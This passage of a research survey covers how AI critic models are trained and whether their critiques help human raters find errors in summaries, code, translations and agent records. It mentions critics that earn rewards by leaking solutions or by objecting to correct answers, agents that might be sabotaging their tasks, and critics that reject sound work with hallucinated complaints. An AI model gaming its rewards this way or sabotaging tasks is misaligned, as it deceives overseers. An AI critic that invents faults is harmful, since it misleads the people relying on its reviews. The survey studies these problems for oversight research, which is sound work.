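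*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this weakness using mathematics problems and small Qwen models. It tested three rewards based on revision. The first rewarded a correct revised answer, and the second rewarded the change in correctness from the first answer to the revised one. These two rewards are nearly the same, because the first answer is already settled when the critic writes. Both made critics too conservative. They protected correct answers but didn't get much better at having wrong ones corrected. The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. Critics trained with it got more wrong answers corrected, but also caused more right answers to become wrong.

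A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an objection gets a wrong answer fixed 30% of the time and spoils a right one 50% of the time, while an answer that draws no objection stays as it is. If the reward is 1 for a correct revision, objecting raises the expected reward only when the critic is more than 62.5% sure that the answer is wrong. With the 0.2 reward, the threshold is 25%. Neither threshold has much to do with judging the answer accurately, and in the experiments each reward improved verdicts on either right or wrong answers but worsened verdicts on the other kind.

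Their remedy was to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it earns a reward for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far from the first-stage critic. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model show what happens without those safeguards:

| Training | MATH: revised answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | AQuA: revised answers correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
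|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage without verdict reward or penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, rewarding the critic only for improved revisions undid much of what it had learned about judging answers. With a critic trained by CTRL's method, 46.1% of final answers on MATH were correct, and 69.3% of the critic's verdicts were correct, so a large improvement in judging led to a modest improvement in final answers.

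The same two-part design works for web pages. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic trained first to judge pages and then to give criticism that improves them outperformed critics trained on either reward alone or on both from the start. But a critic can judge a whole answer correctly without locating its errors. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes critiques that reach the right verdict through wrong steps, and tries to filter them out by sampling several revisions of each answer.

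### Better answers without a located error

A revision can succeed because the reviser made a second attempt, even if the criticism didn't help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback. A large model resolved 70% of the issues without the feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it. A good revision is therefore weaker evidence of useful criticism when the reviser is a stronger model.

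CTRL shows slight evidence of this effect. Programs revised after its critiques had an average similarity of 0.31 to the originals, compared with 0.48 after self-critique. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic recommending major changes when a program needs them, and they may be right. But their fine-tuning had also taught the critic to suggest starting from scratch when a program failed completely, and a reviser can follow that advice without knowing where the error is.

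Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran the most informative control. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same pieces of writing, which started from an average score of 72.33, and varied only the critique:

| Critique given to the reviser | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
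| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain was achievable without a critique. The rest depended on the critique's specific comments on the text, so the trained critic did more than prompt a second attempt. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents and also found that guided revisions gained more than fresh attempts.

A critique can also improve the answer by giving away the solution. The basic reward doesn't discourage this, and writing out the answer may be the easiest way for a critic that can solve the problem to earn the reward. When preparing the fine-tuning data for *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) removed critiques that risked leaking the solution, but the rewards they used afterwards don't penalize leaks.

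### Critics that may not suggest the fix

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) forbade leaks. Their critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, read the record of a much larger coding agent every 5 or 10 steps and check it for 12 predefined categories of error, such as repeating a step, misidentifying the problem, or failing to verify the work. For each error they find, they give a sentence of evidence and a sentence on how to recover.

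The instructions forbid the critic from giving commands, code, or specific technical approaches, and from suggesting where in the code to look. The critic may say that the agent's approach seems wrong but may not propose another. It can therefore point out a mistake in the agent's conduct, but not the location of the bug. The trained critics did not always follow these rules. In one published example, the critic told an agent that kept corrupting a file to rewrite it with a Python script, which is a specific technical approach. The agent then solved the task.

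Gandhi and colleagues did not reward their critics for successful revisions. They trained the critics to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, then trained the smaller one on pairs containing the best and worst of ten critiques, as judged by Opus for correctness and clarity. The critics still helped agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the best small critic for each of six agents raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B resolved 20.4% of issues without a critic, 16.8% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 34.8% with its best small critic.

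Some of this improvement may not come from finding errors. Late in a run, the critics are also instructed to recommend submitting any useful work. GPT-OSS-20B submitted something in 58.4% of its runs alone and in 98.8% with even the untrained critic. Its share of resolved issues rose from 3.0% alone to 6.8% with the untrained critic and 14.8% with the trained one.

The study also tested critiques without the ban. Qwen3-32B, the agent, resolved 40.6% of issues with detailed critiques from Opus and 26.8% with high-level ones. In a sample of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critique in 23 cases with detailed critiques and in one case with high-level critiques. A reward for successful revisions would favour the detailed critic, although much of its advantage came from writing the patch for the agent. Training the small critics on high-level critiques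 worked slightly better than training them on detailed ones, by 3 to 6 tasks out of 500.

### Correct findings that earn nothing

A correct critique can also earn a low reward, like the one in the heap example that named the error but offered no fix. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) give a real example from code review, a comment that code is "unnecessarily complex and not well-written", which is true but gives the reviser nothing to act on. They reward comments that lead a second model to make an edit like the one the developers made.

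A reviser can fail even with excellent feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers, and full solutions where these existed, and had it write feedback. They then hid the final answer from the reviser. After up to ten attempts on AIME competition problems, the best models of the time were still 15 to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by acting on all the good feedback. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the reviser did not use clear and accurate feedback.

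Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, sorted every rejection by its outcome, which makes it possible to work out what the revision reward would have paid. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 of 100 olympiad problems correctly. It then reviewed its own solutions, rejected 59 of them, and revised each of those once:

| Rejected answers | Number | Correct after revision |
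|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the rejection was right | 41 | 9 |
| Correct, so the rejection was wrong | 18 | 15 |

Rewarding correct revised answers would have rewarded 22% of the justified rejections and 83% of the unjustified ones. In the rewarded unjustified cases, the answer stayed correct mainly because the reviser ignored the criticism. GRPO would reduce this problem because it compares critiques of the same answer, so a false objection to a correct answer would gain no advantage over a critique that accepted it. But if the reviser keeps the correct answer in both cases, the false objection isn't penalized either. This was a small pilot with no critic training. A different reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct answer and raised the total to 64.

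### Rewarding the comment as well as the result

Kim and colleagues tried to reward a critique only when it was responsible for the improvement. They gave a judge model the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision, and had it score the critique from 1 to 10 based on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. A critic trained on this score produced the gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for critiques that looked good. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a simpler filter, keeping a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

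In both cases a model still judges whether the weakness is real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) check more directly whether the reported errors are real, and *AdvancedMathBench* does so against experts' annotations. A critique's usefulness also depends on its reader. When Kim and colleagues used critiques to train Qwen3-8B, a critic tailored to that model raised its score by 3.63 points, while critics tailored to two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. If a critic's usefulness varies this much between language models, a good score with one of them is weak evidence that the critic would help a human rater.

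Tang and colleagues come closest to testing whether such training teaches a critic to locate errors. Their critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. When it correctly judges an answer wrong, it also receives a reward equal to the fraction of eight revisions that are correct. They had found that more accurate verdicts alone did little to improve revisions. Fine-tuning raised the critic's verdict accuracy on answers to AIME 2025 problems from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the reviser's accuracy after reading the critiques rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the reviser's accuracy to 18.5%. Another 300 steps raised it to 19.6% with the verdict reward alone and to 21.2% with the revision reward added.

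Tang and colleagues then ran the critics on ProcessBench, using another model to extract from each critique the step it faulted. The average score rose from 49.7 for the untrained Qwen2.5-14B to 68.0 after training, and from 68.8 to 77.1 for a critic built on a stronger reasoning model. Neither critic was trained on labels for individual steps, so critics can learn to locate errors without being rewarded for locating them. But these critics were trained with rewards for both correct verdicts and successful revisions, and the verdict reward could account for the improvement, since looking for the wrong step is a good way to reach the right verdict. They did not report the ProcessBench score of a critic trained on verdicts alone, so it is unclear whether rewarding successful revisions makes a critic better at finding errors.

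## Experiments on whether critics help raters find more errors

A critique that helps a language model revise an answer may not help a person judge it much, so researchers need to test the benefit to raters separately. They usually have one group review answers with critiques and another review the same answers without them, then compare the errors each group reports. The main difficulty is deciding which of those errors are real.

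### Flaws hidden in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a critic trained to imitate human critiques helped people criticize summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom but omits that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. The researchers used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than any in the critic's training, because they expected help to matter more when there was more to read.

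Raters had to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could, with no time limit. In half of the reviews, the rater also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their form and edit it.

Raters who were shown a model's critiques submitted about 50% more critiques in roughly the same time. Most of these came from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of the ones they took from it. The number of critiques rose most for minor errors and omissions, and less for serious errors and inaccuracies. The share of model-written summaries in which raters found something to criticize rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

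These results could mean that the critiques revealed flaws the raters had overlooked. But raters who saw eight plausible complaints about a sound summary and believed them would also submit more critiques and give lower ratings. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations unless somebody knows what is wrong with the summary.

Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Each writer recorded the flaw, checked whether other raters found it, and judged whether those raters' other critiques were valid.

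| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The first row alone doesn't rule out that raters accepted the model's suggestions uncritically, since they would then find the hidden flaw whenever the model did. But they would also accept its bad suggestions, and the share of critiques that were valid barely fell. The number of invalid critiques did rise, from about 0.23 per summary without help to 0.39 with it, because raters wrote more critiques overall. These two figures are calculated from the number of valid critiques and their share of the total.

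The paper gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for each figure in the first row, so a rough 95% interval for the 18-point gain runs from 4 to 32 points. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and raters with help still missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. The critic had also learned from the same pool of raters it helped. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make the raters more careful, a more modest achievement than finding errors that such raters could not find.

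### Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues made the critic's help harder to ignore by having contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT start from its prefilled critique. Other contractors then judged, among other things, whether each finished critique was comprehensive, meaning it missed no clear and severe problem.

Contractors wrote far more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT than without it, on both planted and natural bugs, but CriticGPT's critiques were about as comprehensive without a contractor's help. On natural bugs, the judges preferred the joint critiques overall to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided contractors in 62.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

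The contractors helped mostly by deleting points from CriticGPT's critiques. The joint critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, though more than those contractors wrote alone. The comparison gives no evidence that the contractors found severe bugs CriticGPT had missed.

OpenAI had answers that were rated flawless checked again. Reviewers with critiques marked down 24% of the answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while second raters without critiques marked down 6% of flawless-rated answers in general. Because the percentages have different denominators, the gap between them doesn't establish the larger benefit it seems to show.

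The paper doesn't report how many of these answers the critic flagged, so the total gain is unknown. Suppose the critic flagged 250 out of 1,000. Reviewers with critiques would mark down 24% of the 250, or 60 answers. Second raters would also mark down 60, but they would have to read all 1,000. If the critic flagged 500, reviewers with critiques would mark down 120, twice as many as the second raters.

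The comparison therefore suggests that the critic is good at choosing which answers are worth reviewing again. It doesn't show that a critique makes a rater four times as likely to notice a problem in a given answer. The reviewers had read the critique before judging, and there was no known flaw to check their judgments against, so some of the 24% may come from reviewers believing mistaken critiques. Asking other raters to judge the same selected answers without critiques would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of reading the critique.

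McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, only one of which passed the tests, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. This experiment came closest to the choice that raters make in RLHF, and critiques of both solutions brought no significant improvement. The researchers had needed many attempts by ChatGPT to obtain suitable pairs, but they drew only one critique per solution, from an early critic without the search procedure, and it failed to find the bugs. A current critic might do much better.

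### Developers who looked where the critic pointed

The published CriticGPT results don't show how much the errors contractors found on their own overlapped with those the critic found. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) includes figures that allow a rough estimate of this overlap for a different group of reviewers. In that study, 29 participants, nearly all working developers, did 72 reviews of programs 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers had planted one to seven issues in each program. Most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, but some were logic errors, such as converting a number to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

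A developer started each review with nothing, a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or a complete list of the planted issues. The researchers had compiled the list themselves but presented it as automatically generated, to simulate a near-perfect critic.

| Starting point | Issues reported, average | Planted issues found, typical review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes |
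| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete list | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers working without help found half of the issues. If those given ChatGPT's reviews had independently found the same share, their final reviews would have contained about 71% of the issues (1 − 0.58 × 0.50), but they contained 50%. Some overlap is expected because issues that are easy for ChatGPT to find may also be easy for people, but the developers also searched differently. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who started without one.

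The additional issues in the ChatGPT condition were mostly small. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and ChatGPT's other findings averaged 1.6. Reviewers kept most of these other findings anyway.

With 24 reviews in each condition, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The paper's regression implies that the odds of finding a planted issue with ChatGPT's review were between half and twice the odds without it (95% interval). The differences in time aren't statistically significant either, and they don't suggest that the reviews saved time. Even developers with a complete and correct list had to check each comment against the code.

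The critic in this trial was weak by current standards, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code review agents, cites the trial as a warning against trusting automatic reviews too much. The complete-list condition is the best guide to how reviewers would behave with a stronger critic. Reviewers in that condition kept nearly everything on the list, so a critic with higher recall would probably raise the combined recall of reviewer and critic. It is more doubtful that the reviewers would find anything the critic missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

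### Translators who edited marked spans

Critics that mark spans can save raters some of the work of finding errors and writing criticisms. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* with ESA-AI, a variant of the ESA protocol in which GPT-4 marks the error spans first. The annotator corrects the marks and then assigns a score from 0 to 100 without seeing a score from the model.

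The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native speakers of German, to annotate translations from English into German. The texts came in segments averaging 18 words. The researchers compared the results, in a version of the paper revised in January 2025, with ordinary ESA annotations of the same material:

| | Without marks | Starting from GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
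| Time per error span | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |

The time per span fell by more than half, mainly because there were more spans. GPT-4 had marked 1.51 spans per segment before the translators began, and they finished with 1.63. A translator still needed nearly as long to deal with a segment, and an evaluation team pays for that time. (The 71 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Dividing 52 seconds by 1.63 spans gives 32 seconds, close to the reported 31, but dividing 58 by 0.45 gives 129.)

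A higher count also doesn't establish that the translators found more of the real errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarizes the result as an increase in recall, but nobody knew how many errors these segments contained. The translators may have corrected an earlier tendency to mark too few errors, or may have kept marks they would never have made themselves.

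Zouhar and colleagues planted some errors so that they knew their location. In 12 of every 100 segments, they garbled part of the translation and left that part unmarked. For example, a sentence about postponing a meeting "again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", with GPT-4's mark on a wrong pronoun still in place. Translators who worked with the marks marked the garbled words in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those who worked without them. So the marks don't seem to have stopped translators from reading the rest of the sentence.

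The scores showed the opposite result. Translators without marks scored the garbled version below the original in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for translators with marks. Some translators had presumably noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the words. Such nonsense is also much easier to see than a fluent mistranslation, so the test provides little evidence about subtle errors that a critic misses.

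The missed errors also seem to have made the translators more sceptical of the errors that GPT-4 did report. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a garbled segment and 73% in the document just after it. They made about as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, so there was no sign that they gradually came to accept everything.

Translators added no errors in nearly 90% of the segments where GPT-4 had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had missed little, and calculated that skipping these segments would save almost a quarter of the annotation budget while changing the order of only one pair of translation systems. Translators may also have added nothing because they trusted GPT-4 when it left a segment unmarked, though their behaviour with the garbled words is some evidence against this.

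The scores of two translators who worked from the marks also agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.38 without marks. But two people who start from the same marks would be expected to agree more even if the marks were wrong. A better check is to compare the scores with MQM annotations that experts had made separately for a translation competition. That correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, while GPT-4's marks alone reached 0.42. As with CriticGPT, adding a person brought no visible gain over the critic alone. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen the competition data in training.

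### The effect of a second look

A rater who edits a critic's marks gives the text a second reading, which may help no matter who did the first. *MQM Re-Annotation*, by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025), separated the effect of a second reading from the effect of the critic. Professional translators first marked errors in news translations from scratch. They then edited existing marks without knowing whether these were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's.

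Translators who reviewed their own error annotations marked additional errors equal to 30% of their original total in Chinese–English translations and 41% in English–German ones. A trial that compares one unaided human reading with a human reading after a critic's therefore doesn't show how much of any gain would have come from an ordinary second reading.

Riley and colleagues measured quality by comparing spans with those of other translators, who had edited one another's marks without automatic help. The score is a character-level F1, which is 1 when two annotations match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap.

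| How the translator worked | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Once, from scratch | 0.332 | 0.368 |
| Twice, revising own marks | 0.348 | 0.412 |
| Once, from automatic marks | 0.375 | 0.428 |

Automatic marks helped more than a second reading did and took less time. Working from them took 12% less time than working from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. But the gain depends on the comparison group. Compared with translators who had revised only their own marks, it was zero for Chinese–English and 0.017 for English–German.

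These translators also behaved differently from the contractors and developers who reviewed code. They added about two new errors for every automatic mark they received. The automatic systems marked less than half as many errors as people did, so the translators were unlikely to think the list was complete. Annotating errors was also their regular work. Both factors may have led them to keep searching, but the study did not vary either.

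The translators were less reliable at rejecting bad marks. When the researchers added arbitrary major errors to a colleague's marks, translators left 12.8% of these additions unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Individual translators varied widely, and one kept 78.8%.

### Research reports and agent records

Long outputs are much harder for a rater to check than an 18-word segment. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied reports that AI research agents had written after searching the literature. They asked PhD-level specialists, each with a peer-reviewed publication on the subject of their reports, to check individual claims. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had falsified 120 of these, following a list of errors that real agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or citing a source for something it doesn't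 support.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the known claims correctly. They then saw a fact-checking agent's verdicts and reasons wherever it disagreed with them, and decided whether to change their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9% over two more rounds with stronger agents.

The paper's breakdown of individual decisions makes it possible to compare the specialists with their first assistant:

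| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist afterwards | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The agent was right on about 73% of the claims, so the pair did better than either the specialist or the agent alone. The specialists accepted most of the valid corrections and rejected most of the mistaken ones. This may be partly because each specialist had to commit to a verdict on every claim before seeing the agent's, much as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review. When both were wrong, the specialist never corrected the error, which is unsurprising because only disagreements prompted another look.

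This study had no group that took a second look without an agent, and the results from Google suggest that such a group would have improved too. The first round of auditing added about a third to the time the specialists had already spent. The agent could also have raised the score partly by making specialists more suspicious, because 120 of the 143 claims were false and a person who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Suspicion can't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy eventually exceeded 84% and the specialists often rejected the agent's mistaken verdicts.

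People who check an agent's actions rather than its writing have to read a long record of small steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for the records of a web-browsing agent. The display shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to help reviewers see where to look for errors, but it doesn't point out any itself. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's procedure had looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the rise in confidence suggests that users' feelings about a tool can be a poor measure of how well it works.

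The largest recent comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including plans that might be unsafe and records of agents that might be sabotaging their task. The AI help consisted of suggested answers, not critiques. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons, and others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in.

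Overall accuracy, taking the most common answer of three raters, was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. These differences were small because larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. With Sonnet's help, raters were 7.3 percentage points more accurate on items that Sonnet answered correctly by itself, but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. The pattern with Gemini was similar. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the differences.

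If critiques have the same effect, a rater with a critic will find more of the errors the critic reports and fewer of those it misses. Tufano's developers, who searched more narrowly, fit this prediction, but the translators who marked garbled words do not. Fact-checking trials, including *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which covers nine kinds of assistance, examine more closely when people follow a mistaken assistant.

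### From errors found to a better policy

Raters who find more errors do not necessarily produce better training data. If critiques lower the rating of every answer by the same amount, raters will choose the same answers as before and the reward model will learn nothing new. Raters in the 2022 experiment scored the model's summaries 0.7 points lower with critiques, but this doesn't show whether they would have preferred a different summary. Saunders and colleagues first asked raters to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

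Critiques could even make the choices worse. McAleese and colleagues warned that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. This may have happened in the translation trial, where GPT-4 supplied the marks and was also one of the translation systems being compared. It ranked first both on the marks alone and after translators edited them. It may have deserved first place, but Zouhar and colleagues regarded the result as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model, and suggested using two different models to produce the marks. Developers run a similar risk when their critic and policy come from the same model family.

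To learn whether catching more errors outweighs such biases, researchers would need to compare trained policies using a final test that doesn't rely on the critic. McAleese and colleagues judged comparing trained policies too expensive, and none of these trials measured whether assisted ratings produce a better policy.

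## Criticism of errors that are not there

Raters delete only some of a critic's mistaken comments, and nobody deletes any when software turns the critique directly into a reward. Hallucinated critiques and nitpicks are hard to count because someone has to show that a reported problem isn't real or doesn't matter.

### How researchers count false reports

McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who compared critiques to rate whether each one contained at least one "fake problem" and, separately, whether it contained a nitpick. The contractors did not know who or what had written each critique. Both faults were much more common in CriticGPT's critiques than in those written by people, but less common than in ChatGPT's. The researchers acknowledged that the trained critic's rate was still quite high.

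Part of the gap between models and people probably comes from length, because the question concerns the whole critique and a longer critique has more chances to include a false comment. If each comment had an independent 15% chance of being false, a critique with one comment would contain a false one 15% of the time, and a critique with four would contain at least one 48% of the time. CriticGPT usually made about four comments, and people working alone made fewer than people who had its help.

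The ratings are also noisy. Contractors agreed less about fake problems and nitpicks than about known bugs. To call a problem fake, a contractor has to work out whether the code fails, which is the task raters needed help with.

Researchers can instead compare the critic's reports with a list of known errors, but the list may be incomplete. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction. A report that matches no announced error counts as false, even if it describes a real error that the authors never noticed, so the measured precision is a lower limit on the true precision.

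A firmer figure comes from 16 AI-written research proofs that mathematicians had refereed in detail. GPT-5.5 checked each proof in self-contained parts and found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, with a precision of 77%.

The simplest test is to give the critic a fully correct answer. Any error it reports is then false or trivial, so nobody has to match its comments to a list of known errors.

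### Why critics find fault with sound work

Developers ask critics for faults, and the request itself seems to make models more likely to report one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked five models whether each program met its requirement, without letting them run it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program as well if the verdict was negative. On HumanEval, one of the three collections of tasks, the models rejected this share of the correct programs:

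| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when prompted for a verdict and a fix than when prompted for a verdict alone. The prompts told the models to give the verdict first, so faulty explanations are unlikely to have caused the incorrect rejections. Two of the three steps in the longest prompt apply only if the code is wrong, which may suggest to the model that it is.

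The longer prompts caught a few more bugs. With them, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy programs on MBPP, another of the collections, down from 19, but it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184. These models are old. Jin and Chen also note that some requirements allow more than one reading, so a few of the rejections may be defensible.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found the same tendency earlier. It reduced the problem by not asking the model for a fix and having it list the requirements before checking the code against them.

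Judging critics by how many real bugs they find also favors long lists, which contain more real bugs and more invented ones. A developer who chooses between critics by their recall on planted bugs will therefore tend to choose one that reports more bugs that don't exist.

False comments persist partly because they take effort to refute. In one of OpenAI's published examples, CriticGPT reviews a Python program that encrypts and decrypts text. One criticism is that the program imports the library pycryptodome as `Crypto` instead of its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`. Another is that the program discards the tag that would reveal tampering with a message.

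The paper notes that at least one comment is a hallucination but doesn't identify it. The objection about the tag is sound. The other comment is more likely to be the hallucination, because pycryptodome does install under the name `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` is the name used by a related package, pycryptodomex. To reject the critic's short complaint, a rater would have to look up how the two packages differ.

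### Better answers lower a critic's precision

A critic's precision depends on how many errors the answer contains. Suppose an answer has 50 sentences and 2 are wrong. A critic that catches 80% of wrong sentences and flags 5% of correct ones will report, on average, 1.6 real errors (80% of 2) and 2.4 false ones (5% of 48), so its precision is 40%.

Now suppose the developer trains a better policy, whose answers average 0.5 wrong sentences. The critic hasn't changed:

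| Policy | Wrong sentences | Real errors reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Better | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 14% |

In general, for an answer with *n* sentences, of which *w* are wrong, a critic with recall *r* that flags a fraction *f* of the sound sentences has this precision:

```
precision = r·w / (r·w + f·(n − w))
```

Higher recall raises precision only slightly when errors are rare. Even if the critic caught every error in the better policy's answers, its precision would rise only to 17%. To get back to 40% with the original recall, it would have to flag only 1.2% of sound sentences instead of 5%.

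The effect on perfect answers is worse. If the critic flags each correct sentence independently with a probability of 5%, a perfect 50-sentence answer has only an 8% chance of receiving no comments. A developer who rewarded only answers without comments would withhold the reward from 92% of perfect answers of this length.

A published precision figure therefore applies only to answers with a similar number of errors. In Barkallah and colleagues' test, 13 of the 16 refereed proofs were flawed, and they contained 24 errors in total. The critic's recall of 66% and precision of 77% imply about 5 false reports. If the same critic made as many false reports on 16 proofs with only 2 errors in total, its precision would be a little over 20%.

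### What critics do with correct work

Recent models still object to a good deal of correct work, though how much varies widely. For *AdvancedMathBench*, mathematicians judged 888 proofs that models had written for university-level problems, and then models judged the same proofs. The results for four of them show how closely strictness and thoroughness go together:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for reasons that match the experts' |
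|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely objected to a valid proof, but it also accepted most of the invalid ones. When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete by the experts' standard about a quarter of the time (last column), which a count of verdicts misses.

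GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and 94 of those rejections came from treating a nitpick as a serious error. The nitpicks were about things like conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and notation.

The models that reviewed code in Jin and Chen's study behaved differently. In 48% of their 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, they claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the explanations were hallucinated critiques. The difference may arise because convention partly determines how much detail a proof needs, but not whether a short program does what the task asks.

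A more suspicious critic is not necessarily more thorough. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that would help a small model find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. With some of these prompts, the model rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. With the strictest, named Extreme Skeptic, it still identified the right error in only 108 of the 140 flawed proofs.

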